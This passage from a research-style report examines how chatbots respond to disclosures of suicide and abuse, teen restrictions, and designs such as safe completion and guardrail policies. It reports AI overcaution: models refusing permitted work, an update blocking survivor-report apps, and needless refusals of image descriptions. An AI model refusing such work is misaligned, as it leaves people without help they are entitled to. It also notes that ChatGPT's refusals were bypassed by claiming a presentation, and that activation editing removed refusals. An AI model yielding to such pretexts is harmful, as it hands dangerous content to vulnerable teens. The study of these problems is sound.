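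Random variation in a model's responses can also look like bias. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), a study of requests to alter photographs, sent each request five times under identical conditions and found that a model could refuse on one try and comply on another. GPT's refusal rates also differed between edits involving gay identities and those involving straight ones. An experiment that sends each version once needs many different prompts to distinguish such a gap from chance. This may be a smaller problem for text requests. When Jordan sent each refused request four more times, only 2% to 15% of the requests, depending on the model, got both answers and refusals across those four tries.

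The same model can behave differently depending on how people access it. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked chatbots to score a piece of ethnonationalist pseudoscience. On the web, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs. Through the API, the connection that programmers use, the same version gave a score every time. GPT-5.1 Chat refused only through the API. Most people looking for help use an app, as Callihoo and colleagues did, and the app's developer may have added instructions or filters. Li and colleagues used the API, and Haq and Saldías ran their models on their own computers, so neither experiment would detect those additions.

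## How chatbots treat people who disclose suicidal thoughts or abuse

Most of the experiments above counted how often a chatbot declined a task, but people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or abuse often haven't given it one. A crisis counselor would keep talking to someone who discloses distress by writing "I don't want to be here anymore", and also to someone who asks for the quickest way to die, while withholding the method. A ban on suicide as a subject ends both conversations.

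A chatbot can be right to refuse a request but word the refusal badly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests of 14 kinds to 16 models. Refusals about suicide and self-harm contained more empathy and apologies than other refusals, but about 40% of them also presented what the user wanted as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude because people who harm themselves may already feel ashamed. The researchers analyzed only the wording of the refusals, so the study doesn't show how users would have reacted to them.

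### Replies to suicidal posts

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of how models respond to disclosures. They used 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people with suicidal thoughts support one another, and 1,743 from two collections of social media posts annotated for self-harm. They sent each post to eight models with four versions of the prompt. The first only asked for a kind, clear and helpful reply. The second added labels describing the post, such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. The third instead added a protocol the team had developed with clinicians, and the fourth added both. This design separates the effect of telling a model what a post is about from the effect of telling it what to do.

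Another model, GPT-5-nano, classified a reply as a refusal if the chatbot declined outright, only referred the person elsewhere, or ignored the specifics of the post. It classified a reply as risky if the reply had at least one of 29 faults, such as overlooking the person's distress, stigmatizing them, or giving false information.

Without labels or the protocol, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% to 19%, GPT-4o-mini refused 3% to 7%, and the other five models refused at most 3%. These rates are values of *f* in the burden formula for people who disclose suicidal thoughts, and they depend mostly on which model a person uses. The table shows results for three models on the r/SuicideWatch posts.

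| | Phi-4-mini: refused | Phi-4-mini: risky | Llama-3.1-8B: refused | Llama-3.1-8B: risky | Gemini 3.8 Flash: refused | Gemini 3.8 Flash: risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 21.5% | 49.3% | 12.9% | 55.5% | 0.4% | 17.8% |
| With labels | 18.6% | 59.4% | 1.2% | 71.8% | 0.6% | 18.6% |
| With protocol | 10.7% | 5.2% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| With both | 0.7% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.3% | 1.9% |

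With labels, Llama almost never refused, but more of its replies were risky. On the r/SuicideWatch posts, labels made risky replies significantly more common for four of the eight models and less common for none. On posts from X (formerly Twitter), labels raised the share of Gemma-3-27B's replies that contained false information from 14% to 63%. Some of these replies recommended dubious or irrelevant support services, or more drastic steps than the situation called for.

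The protocol worked much better. On its own, it significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and collection, and combined with the labels it did so in all 24. It also reduced refusals by the models that had refused most often.

The protocol has three levels. At the crisis level, for anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts, the reply must show concern, acknowledge the person's distress in a sentence or two, and give the numbers for emergency services and the 988 crisis line. It must urge the person to contact someone they trust and end by asking whether they are safe. It should stay under about 150 words and contain no general advice or coping exercises. At the elevated level, for signs such as hopelessness, the model checks on the person's safety and may suggest one simple coping step. At the standard level, it helps with whatever the person asked and doesn't raise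 suicide unless the post calls for it.

Giving roughly the same short reply to everyone who mentions suicidal thoughts is still partly a topic rule. Unlike a block page, though, the reply responds to the person and includes a question for them.

Some of the improvement probably comes from the fact that a 150-word message with the phone numbers supplied in advance has few chances to include false information. Some of the researchers behind the protocol also developed the original version of the list of faults, so a reply that follows the protocol may be more likely to pass. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't show whether a person in crisis would find a reply supportive.

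### Why removing refusals isn't enough

Goel and colleagues also changed two of the models internally. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for ordinary harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. None of these requests concerned suicide or self-harm. The difference between the averages is a "refusal direction", a pattern that is stronger when the model is about to refuse.

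Removing this pattern from Phi-4-mini cut its refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 12%. The model also refused fewer suicidal posts, so it seems to refuse people in distress partly through the same mechanism it uses for harmful requests. This fits Xue and colleagues' account of refusal triggers, but it doesn't prove that the model mistakes a disclosure for a harmful request.

Removing the pattern also made risky replies more common. The researchers tested each model on a set of posts, half of which it had originally refused. On the r/SuicideWatch posts, Llama's refusals fell from 34.0% to 0.3%, but its risky replies rose from 48.2% to 71.9%. Phi-4-mini's refusals fell from 35.3% to 18.6%, and its risky replies rose from 44.7% to 71.4%. Both models also became less likely to mention suicide or self-harm. A developer who simply trained a chatbot to refuse less could therefore end up with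 one that replies pleasantly without addressing a suicide risk.

Phi-4-mini refused half of these posts the first time, but only 35.3% when the researchers ran the unmodified model again. This means that at least 29% of the posts it first refused were not refused the second time. Someone in crisis who got a refusal could often have gotten an answer by sending the same message again, but may well not have tried.

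### After someone turns down a referral

Leading chatbots almost always respond to an explicit mention of suicide by referring the user to outside help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. California has required companion chatbots to make such referrals since January 2026.

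The scripted user then refused the referral up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01. Eight of the chatbots stopped recommending it after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five product lines where the researchers tested two versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

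It isn't obvious whether a chatbot should keep recommending outside help to someone who repeatedly declines it. A person who has said no ten times and keeps getting the same phone number may feel that the chatbot is refusing to talk. Goel and colleagues would count a reply that contained only the number as a refusal. But chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could lead someone to rely on software instead of a person.

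How often a chatbot repeats a referral is also a poor measure of its attention to the person's safety. Nearly every reply from the Claude models included a question about safety while the user was declining help, though they rarely repeated the referral. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral, but only 0.7% of its replies included a question about safety once the user had changed the subject.

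Suicide prevention volunteers learn to find out what is keeping someone from getting help. The chatbots asked about this in only 2% of the replies that urged outside help. A user might fear a hospital bill or a parent's reaction, and a chatbot that doesn't ask can't suggest ways around such obstacles.

The researchers used the chatbots through the API instead of an app, and the scripted user never explained or softened a refusal, so real people's conversations could go quite differently.

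### Answers to survivors of abuse

The best evidence on abuse concerns a narrow but common problem: abusive partners using phones, shared accounts and tracking devices to monitor and harass people. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots on 193 questions about such abuse, collected from Reddit, Quora and earlier research. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two built for abuse survivors, Aimee and Ruth. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth.

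No model refused a survivor's question. However, experts checked 268 answers and rated 86% of them imperfect, meaning they had at least one shortcoming in accuracy, completeness or safety. Many of these answers would still have been useful, but some had serious faults. In 80 cases, a model failed to warn that changing a device or account could provoke the abuser. In 21 cases, a model recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, for problems it can't stop, such as spyware. The two specialized chatbots did no better than the general ones.

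The absence of refusals is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4o's instructions described it as an advocate for abuse victims, and each question began with the user saying they were a victim. A survivor who typed only "how do I find spyware on a phone" would give the model less evidence of a legitimate purpose. The models are also old.

The argument for a ban is stronger for abuse than for suicidal disclosures. Of the 193 questions, 54 seemed like they might come from abusers, such as one asking which spyware works on a recent iPhone. All four models gave answers that could help an abuser, and Ruth and Aimee answered about two-thirds of these questions. If real requests had the same mix, with 2.6 benign questions for each harmful one, a complete ban would prevent as much harm as it caused if one misuse did as much harm as 2.6 wrongful blocks. The real ratio could be very different, because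 the researchers chose the questions to cover many kinds of abuse. A ban would also take away the imperfect answers that survivors get now.

### What child-safety experts say about refusals

For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026), Cha, Shukla and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who work with vulnerable young people. Many of the practitioners were social workers, therapists or psychologists. The researchers had an AI agent generate 100 messages from imaginary young people, based on documented kinds of harm, and chose 12. They showed each practitioner pairs of real chatbot replies to two or three of these.

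Practitioners objected to refusals that offered nothing else. One said that a student who finally asks for help and doesn't get it may conclude that "you can never reach out for any type of support". Another thought it irresponsible to leave a child without follow-up or a connection to someone else.

They were just as critical of some replies that did answer the question. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot suggested gifts without mentioning the age difference. In another, someone wanted to help a person who had overdosed, and a chatbot explained which drugs cause an overdose. A practitioner worried that a young person could use the answer as instructions. The earlier example of the friend hoarding painkillers raises the same problem.

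Some replies looked responsible but might not have helped. A chatbot told a hungry child to talk to a parent, who could be the reason there was no food. One practitioner thought a teenager who didn't recognize a relationship as abusive would never call a "national sexual assault" hotline.

The researchers deliberately chose replies that differed, such as one that refused and one that didn't, so the study can't show how often chatbots refuse. No young people took part. The practitioners sometimes disagreed, but they broadly agreed that a chatbot should connect a child to people who can help, which neither a bare refusal nor a list of gift ideas does.

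### Two reports from the field

In May 2025, an update to Google's Gemini appears to have broken apps for survivors of sexual violence. Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* reports that Jack Darcy, a developer in Brisbane, had built apps that turned survivors' accounts into structured reports for legal use. The apps relied on settings that let developers loosen Gemini's safety filters. Darcy said that after the update, Gemini would not process accounts of sexual violence regardless of these settings, and some users were cut off while telling their stories. Another developer's app for people with PTSD reportedly failed in the same way.

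A post on Google's developer forum, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, apparently from Darcy's team, says that therapists who had started using the tool were demanding answers. It doesn't say how many survivors were affected or include examples of the refusals. The team also had a commercial interest, because it was negotiating a contract with Google worth at least $10,000 a month. Another user replied that the new model was a preview for testing, not for use in finished products. Google told the press that it knew of the report but didn't explain the change. If the account is accurate, it is an unusually clear case of a topic ban that neither the survivors nor the developer had chosen harming the people it was presumably meant to protect.

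Gabrielle Shaw, chief executive of the British charity the National Association for People Abused in Childhood (NAPAC), says that callers to its support line have begun to report that ChatGPT referred them. The Irish Examiner's *ChatGPT driving rise in reports of ‘satanic’ organised ritual abuse, say experts* reports that Shaw has "mixed feelings" about people using ChatGPT as therapy but welcomes it as a route into support. For ChatGPT to refer them, these callers must have been able to discuss their abuse with it.

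NAPAC hasn't published a count of these calls, and it hears only from people whose conversation with ChatGPT led them to call. Darcy heard from people whose tool had stopped working. Neither account measures how often chatbots help survivors or turn them away.

### Evidence that filters block too little

Some evidence suggests that safety systems are not mostly an obstacle to supportive conversations. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three moderation systems on transcripts of 258 counseling sessions between people, 154 high-quality and 104 low-quality. OpenAI's system flagged 2% and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, but about 90% of its flags were for "specialized advice", which includes medical advice and so covers much ordinary counseling.

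All three systems missed most of the therapist responses that human annotators considered harmful or inappropriate. OpenAI's caught 9%, ShieldGemma 3% and Llama Guard 34%. Llama Guard was hardly more likely to flag a harmful response than a harmless one. The paper reports its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of harmful responses it flags and the share of harmless ones it leaves alone) as 51%, which means that it flagged about 33% of the harmless responses.

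This should reassure anyone who worries that OpenAI's filter would interrupt a conversation about feelings. It is weaker evidence about conversations on suicide, because the sessions covered many kinds of problems, such as anger at a supervisor. The catch rates are low partly because companies built these systems to find content such as hate and violence, which bad counseling often doesn't contain. The exact figures are also uncertain. ShieldGemma's and Llama Guard's catch rates match 1/35 and 12/35, so they may rest on as few as 35 harmful responses. A system that flagged 34% of harmful responses and 33% of harmless ones couldn't have flagged 28% overall, so the two sets of results must describe different units of text.

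*Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group. The group's researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and classified more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses as dangerous. ChatGPT wrote suicide notes for one fictional girl to leave her parents, siblings and friends, and gave another an extreme diet with a list of appetite-suppressing drugs. When it refused, the researchers could usually get what they wanted by saying it was for a presentation or a friend.

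CCDH campaigns against online harms and chose both the prompts and the definition of "dangerous". Its researchers were trying to get harmful answers, so the result doesn't show how often real teenagers get them. ChatGPT also frequently gave out a crisis hotline. But however often this happens, a chatbot shouldn't write a 13-year-old's suicide note, and a topic ban that applied regardless of the user's excuses would have prevented it.

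### Limits for minors

In 2024, a mother in Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death.

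Both OpenAI and Meta soon restricted the subject for minors. Meta said at the end of August that it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers, and to direct them to expert resources. Reporters had recently revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with users under 18, even for creative writing. This keeps teenagers from getting around the ban by presenting a request as fiction, but it also denies help to a teenager who wants to write a story about a friend's suicide.

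These were topic-level bans, and the companies had understandable reasons for them. If a chatbot talks to a suicidal teenager who then dies, the transcript can become evidence in a lawsuit, but if it declines and the teenager tells no one, any harm from the refusal may leave no record. As with school filters under CIPA, the company bears much more of the consequences of a harmful conversation than of a harmful refusal.

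Both companies have since put more emphasis on alerting parents to suicide risk. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, including notifications when ChatGPT detects acute distress. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI combined these and other protections in a teen version, which it also applies to anyone its software judges to be under 18. The company said it aimed to reduce teenagers' exposure to harmful content while preserving their ability to "learn, create, and explore".

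In July 2026, Meta announced in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* that it would tell parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their child discussed suicide or self-harm with its chatbot. It was also using feedback from more than 75 clinicians to improve the chatbot's replies to teenagers on these subjects. Meta extended alerts to Facebook in October, according to *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (Bell, 2026).

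By contrast, OpenAI has tightened its limits on teenagers' questions about weapons. *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) reports that the new limits apply even if a question "appears harmless", which makes them close to a topic-level ban. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) adds that they restrict practical information about weapons for users under 18. OpenAI has also faced lawsuits over violence, including one from seven families of victims of a school shooting in British Columbia. The burden of the limits will fall on teenagers with harmless reasons to ask, such as those who hunt or have found a gun at home.

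A chatbot's actual behavior can differ a lot from its announced rules. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, a unit of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version appeared. Afterward, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought it should have made. Nepal and colleagues found almost no missing referrals, but their scripted user stated suicidal thoughts outright, while the institute tested prompts about several mental health conditions on teenagers' accounts.

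The alerts were also unreliable. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating produced no alert. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations triggered one. Accounts that testers registered as adults never switched to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13.

A working alert could save a life, but it could also keep some teenagers from saying anything. One practitioner in Cha and colleagues' study thought that merely mentioning that school staff have to report abuse was "probably going to scare a kid into not seeking help". The risk is greatest for teenagers whose parents are the problem or who would have to come out to explain what was wrong.

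### Nobody has measured the effect on help-seeking

No published study appears to have measured whether these limits make teenagers more or less likely to get help. Goel and colleagues scored chatbot replies, Nepal and colleagues used a scripted user, and both groups say the effect on help-seeking remains untested. Cha and colleagues cite research in which young people who met barriers put off seeking help, but that research concerned help from people, not chatbots. A teenager who gets a refusal and a phone number may call, turn to a less careful chatbot, or give up.

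OpenAI is in a good position to measure how the limits in its teen version affect teenagers who disclose suicidal thoughts or abuse. It introduced that version gradually, so for a while only some teenagers had the new limits. If the order was random, the company could compare how often the two groups opened a link to a crisis line or returned to the subject later. These measures are imperfect, since someone who opens a link may not call, but they would be better than anything available now. OpenAI could include the comparison in the Community Safety Report it plans to publish in 2027.

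## Rules based on intent or harm instead of topic

Suppose three people each ask a chatbot, "How do traffickers keep people from leaving?" The first is a woman whose boyfriend makes her sell sex and keeps her passport. The second is a researcher writing a training course for hotel staff. The third is a trafficker. None of them says anything else. The table shows the response each would get under five designs.

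| Design | Victim | Researcher | Trafficker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-level ban | A refusal, perhaps with a hotline number | The same refusal | The same refusal |
| Intent-based rule | An answer if she explains herself or the chatbot guesses right | An answer after explaining the project | An answer after a convincing lie |
| Harm-based rule that can only answer or refuse | A full answer | A full answer | A full answer |
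| Safe completion | The common tactics, without operational detail | The same, possibly too general for the course | The same, with little that is new to a trafficker |
| Referral with an answer | The common tactics, plus a safe way to reach a hotline | The same, plus a number the researcher doesn't need | The same |

A useful answer would explain that traffickers take identity documents, impose debts that nobody could pay off, threaten relatives, and tell victims that the police will arrest them. Anti-trafficking organizations publish lists like this to help victims and bystanders recognize the signs. A trafficker probably knows this already. Refusing therefore prevents very little harm, and even a modest loss to the other two people outweighs it in the break-even calculation.

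The answers should differ once the users say more. If the woman mentions her passport, the chatbot can tell her how to replace it and warn her that her boyfriend may check her phone. If the trafficker asks how to stop a particular woman from leaving, the chatbot should refuse.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI used to train its models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this can fail. Two requests asked o3, an older OpenAI model, for the same electrical specifications for remotely igniting a material used in fireworks. o3 supplied the figures when the request read like an engineering problem but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", so an arsonist who wrote like an engineer would have gotten more help than an honest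 hobbyist who asked plainly.

Safe-completion training focuses on the answer instead. In the first of its two stages, a model is given a request and OpenAI's written policy on the subject, reasons about the policy and answers. A second model discards answers that break the policy. Researchers then train a new model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it. The new model learns to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

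In the second stage, the model tries out answers and gets a reward for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, a general overview scores 0.6 and 1, and detailed criminal instructions score 1 and 0. The rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and 0, so training favors the overview. An answer can also earn the helpfulness score indirectly, such as by suggesting a safe alternative.

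Because the scores are multiplied, a minor violation doesn't rule an answer out. An answer that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would get a reward of 0.63, higher than the overview's. Only a severe or definite violation brings the reward to zero.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on crime. The old version told the model to refuse anything too close to advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the model should consider whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. In the paper's example, the model may answer a question about car thieves' most effective strategies with a broad overview of well-known methods. The question about traffickers is similar. If a user states a harmful intent, such as "I want to blow up this building", the model should politely refuse even a question it would normally answer.

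### What the tests of safe completion found

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new safety training but differed from o3 in many other ways. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, judged answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to crime.

| | Refusal training | Safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
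|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answer judged more helpful than its rival's | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The first two columns are the better evidence because only the safety training changed between them. Reviewers found safe completion much more helpful and at least as safe. Its failures were also milder, and it produced a third fewer answers that reviewers considered clearly unsafe.

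A larger test, with about 9,000 prompts and a model as the judge, showed less benefit for the people whom topic bans burden. In its controlled comparison, safe completion improved helpfulness by a small but significant amount on harmless and ambiguous prompts. The improvement was much larger, more than one point on a four-point scale, on prompts that the judge considered malicious. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a reply with safety education 2, so this gain may largely mean that refusals became more informative. Some of it probably reached people with honest purposes, though, because the software that labeled intent tended to call ambiguous prompts malicious.

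The researchers didn't compare groups of users, and their breakdown by subject covers crime, erotic content, hate and private information, but not suicide. So the results support the claim that a developer can offer more help without reducing safety, but they don't show that the gap between groups shrinks.

### A harder test with images

*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested 18 models that can read images and found that they rarely produced safe completions. The test asked each model to describe pictures of written text, such as a request for instructions to commit a crime. The ideal response described the picture and warned about the text without repeating the harmful part.

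GPT-5-Nano did this most often, in 12.9% of cases. The full GPT-5 did it in 2.2% of cases and described the image in 97.2%. GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the time, but only 0.6% of the time when similar images had harmless text.

The low scores partly reflect a debatable standard. A picture of the question "How to make a bomb?" contains no instructions for making one, and a blind user might just want to know what it says. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that someone may need a description to help a person who has posted about self-harm. On that view, GPT-5's plain descriptions were mostly fine, and GPT-4.1 was wrong to refuse.

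Another problem is that the paper's refusal measure counts an ideal response as a refusal, so the human baseline scores 100% for both safe completion and refusal. Refusals made up 14.5% of GPT-5-Nano's responses, and most of them were therefore probably safe completions. Anyone who counts only refusals could conclude that a model had become more restrictive when it had become more careful.

The models' decisions also depended on language. Translating the text in the images into Chinese cut GPT-5-Nano's rate of direct answers from 86% to 62%. The same written rule could therefore give Chinese speakers less help. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test used a single task, so the results are weak evidence of how today's chatbots would answer a question about trafficking.

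### Retraining on harmless requests about the same subject

A developer can also have the model continue to either answer or refuse, but correct what it has learned to refuse. Xue and colleagues traced over-refusal to harmless phrases in harmful training requests. To correct it, they trained a model on 248 harmless requests built from those phrases. For comparison, they trained another copy on about 22,000 ordinary instructions.

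The uncensored Llama 3 refused 99.9% of a set of especially hard harmless prompts from OR-Bench with the ordinary instructions, and 59.2% with the 248 matched requests. It also complied with more harmful requests on a separate test, 8.0% compared with 1.4%.

If those rates held for a subject with 99 harmless requests for every harmful one, training on the matched data would prevent about 610 refusals of harmless requests for each additional harmful request the model answered. That tradeoff is good for most questions about trafficking, but it would be terrible for questions about making a pandemic virus. The 59% refusal rate is also still far too high, since the model refused only 17% of the same prompts before any of this training.

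The matched requests had to be close to the harmful ones. When the researchers used looser paraphrases, the refusal rate for ordinary requests from another collection rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%. A developer who wants a chatbot to answer trafficking survivors should therefore train it on harmless questions about trafficking, because more recipes and homework help may do little. Jigsaw's researchers did the same by giving their classifier harmless sentences about gay people.

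### Kinder refusals

*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve refusals themselves, drawing on crisis counseling and related methods. Each refusal has four parts: a warm acknowledgment with a gentle no, a small step the person can take, a referral, and a hopeful closing. The refusals cover suicide, substance use, weapons, violence and sexual crimes, including trafficking.

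The researchers put these instructions into a prompt for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B and tested it on 500 requests. The share of replies that pointed to outside help rose from 65% to 95%, and an overall quality score rose from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100. A model did the scoring, and its agreement with two human raters was moderate to substantial.

But the prompt also made the model refuse more safe requests. The refusal rate on XSTest's 250 safe prompts rose from 12.4% (31 prompts) with a generic prompt to 24.0% (60 prompts). The quality score couldn't detect this problem because refusing was one of the four things it rewarded.

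Barmina and colleagues also trained the approach into the model directly. That version refused only 3.6% of the safe XSTest prompts, but it also refused just 17% of the unsafe ones, compared with 59% for the original model. Within the five subjects, it tended to respond with a crisis template. Sometimes it mistook a victim or witness for a perpetrator and encouraged them to reflect on their conduct. A trafficking victim might be worse off with such a reply than with a block page, because the reply implies that she did something wrong.

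*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a similar approach. It adjusts a model's internal activity so that refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives, while deliberately leaving unchanged which requests the model refuses. Either method could improve a justified refusal. But if the model refuses a question it should answer, the victim still doesn't find out how traffickers keep people from leaving. She needs both the answer and the referral. The clinician protocol for suicidal posts comes closer, since it has the chatbot respond to what the person wrote.

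### Guardrail models with a written policy

Operators can also change the rule outside the chatbot. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a guardrail model released in October 2025, checks each text against a policy the operator writes in ordinary language. A policy on trafficking could allow descriptions of traffickers' methods and prohibit advice on controlling a particular person. The operator can revise the policy without retraining anything, and can publish it so that users know the rule.

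A written policy helps only if the model follows it, and the guardrail models that Chance and Chang tested on reclaimed slurs often didn't. Newer models may do better, but an operator should test a policy on real examples of content it allows and content it prohibits before relying on it.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on who is judging. The operator still has to decide whether to allow such content, block it, or send it for closer review. A school that blocks everything labeled controversial may come close to a topic ban, while a service for adults could allow most of it.

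### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, mostly rejects topic bans for adults. When OpenAI revised it in February 2025, the company said that models should be open to discussing controversial subjects but should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, that version completely prohibited only sexual content involving minors. Under that version, models were also supposed to comply when users asked them to transform sensitive material. That would cover an app that turns a survivor's account of sexual violence into a report, the kind of app that Gemini's 2025 update reportedly broke.

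One of the red lines in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* prohibits using the company's models to facilitate human trafficking. This wording prohibits helping traffickers without banning discussion of trafficking.

Anthropic goes further in describing the drawbacks of caution. Its constitution for Claude states that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". The failures it lists include assuming bad intent unnecessarily, citing very unlikely harms, and judging a request harmful by "superficial features". Fortune (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying that models need to apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules."

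Anthropic still uses intent and harm to set limits. Claude should not help someone who has clearly shown that they intend to hurt others, such as a person asking how to get unsupervised access to children. It should also withhold serious help with biological weapons even when the user is probably a legitimate vaccine researcher, because the risk of helping the wrong person is too high.

Under the constitution, Claude should also make it clear when it is giving only part of the help, instead of passing off a weaker answer as its best, though it need not give its reasons. This matters for safe completion because a trafficking victim who thinks a thin answer is complete may stop looking instead of asking a hotline for the rest.

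A company's models don't always follow its written rules. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 refuses many legitimate biology prompts, which seems to conflict with a warning against judging by surface features.

### Hidden purposes and the cost of explaining them

The usual objection to intent-based rules is that software can't observe intent and people can fake it, as researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate did with ChatGPT.

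Faked reasons can make a rule block harmless requests more often than harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about trafficking only if the user gives a good reason. Perhaps 40% of harmless users bother to give one, while 90% of misusers, who expect suspicion, have made one up in advance. The rule then blocks 60% of harmless requests and 10% of harmful ones.

This is a strong argument against sharing dangerous information because of a user's stated reasons, but a much weaker one against considering intent at all, because few people pretend to be worse than they are. A chatbot can ignore claims of good intent when it decides what is too dangerous to share, and still refuse someone who states a harmful purpose. It will sometimes misread people. For example, a father who asks how to stop his daughter from leaving with an older man may sound like a trafficker when he is trying to protect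 her from one. The chatbot would do better to ask him briefly what is going on than to refuse.

The people who raise a subject most often would have to answer the most questions about their intent, and they may also have the most to lose by answering. A closeted teenager would have to come out on a school computer, and a trafficking victim would have to describe her situation in writing that her boyfriend might read.

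Having the software guess users' identities isn't a good solution either. GLAAD's *Build for Everyone*, a 2026 set of recommendations for AI companies, warns that models can infer someone's sexual orientation or gender identity from their behavior. More than 60 countries criminalize same-sex relationships, so a record of these guesses could put people in danger. GLAAD wants companies to build systems that never guess, track or expose these traits, and to keep as little data as possible about users who haven't opted in.

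A harm-based rule avoids most of this, because a model following it can give the same answer to everyone who asks the same thing. It serves experts less well. The hotel researcher may need details that a safe completion leaves out, and a licensed fireworks technician got less from GPT-5 than from o3. Developers could offer verified accounts to professionals who need more, since it is reasonable to ask a fireworks company to verify itself, but they could not reasonably ask this of a victim.

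### Judgment is less predictable than a list

A blocklist gives the same result every time, and users can learn what is on it, whereas a model that weighs harms may answer a question one day and refuse it the next. Anthropic compares Claude to an experienced professional who can weigh competing considerations. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* argues that because language models predict the next piece of text from statistical patterns, telling one to use judgment gives it freedom without the discernment that would justify it.

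There is evidence for the worry. o3 treated the two fireworks requests in opposite ways, and translating a sentence changed what GPT-5-Nano did. But knowing how a model produces text isn't enough to judge how good its decisions are. Developers can measure that by sending the same request many times, in many wordings, and checking the results. Some models, such as Qwen-2.5-7B in Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, already do well.

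A list of banned words is also arbitrary for someone looking for help. Even when software applies it reliably, two people with the same need get different results if one happens to use a listed word.

When predictability matters a lot, an operator can write a harm-based rule as a short list of signals, as Meta did with "shaheed". Moderators and users can check for a weapon in a picture more easily than they can weigh a post's overall potential for harm. However, such a list misses some harmful posts.

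### Whose idea of harm?

A rule against harm has to rely on somebody's view of what is harmful. Nearly everyone agrees that trafficking is harmful, but people agree much less about sexuality.

GLAAD's president, Sarah Kate Ellis, writes that "Neutrality is no longer an option" for companies. The organization wants them to go beyond rigid filters, consult LGBTQ experts, keep updating their systems as new slurs appear, and have trained people make the final decision whenever there is potential for harm.

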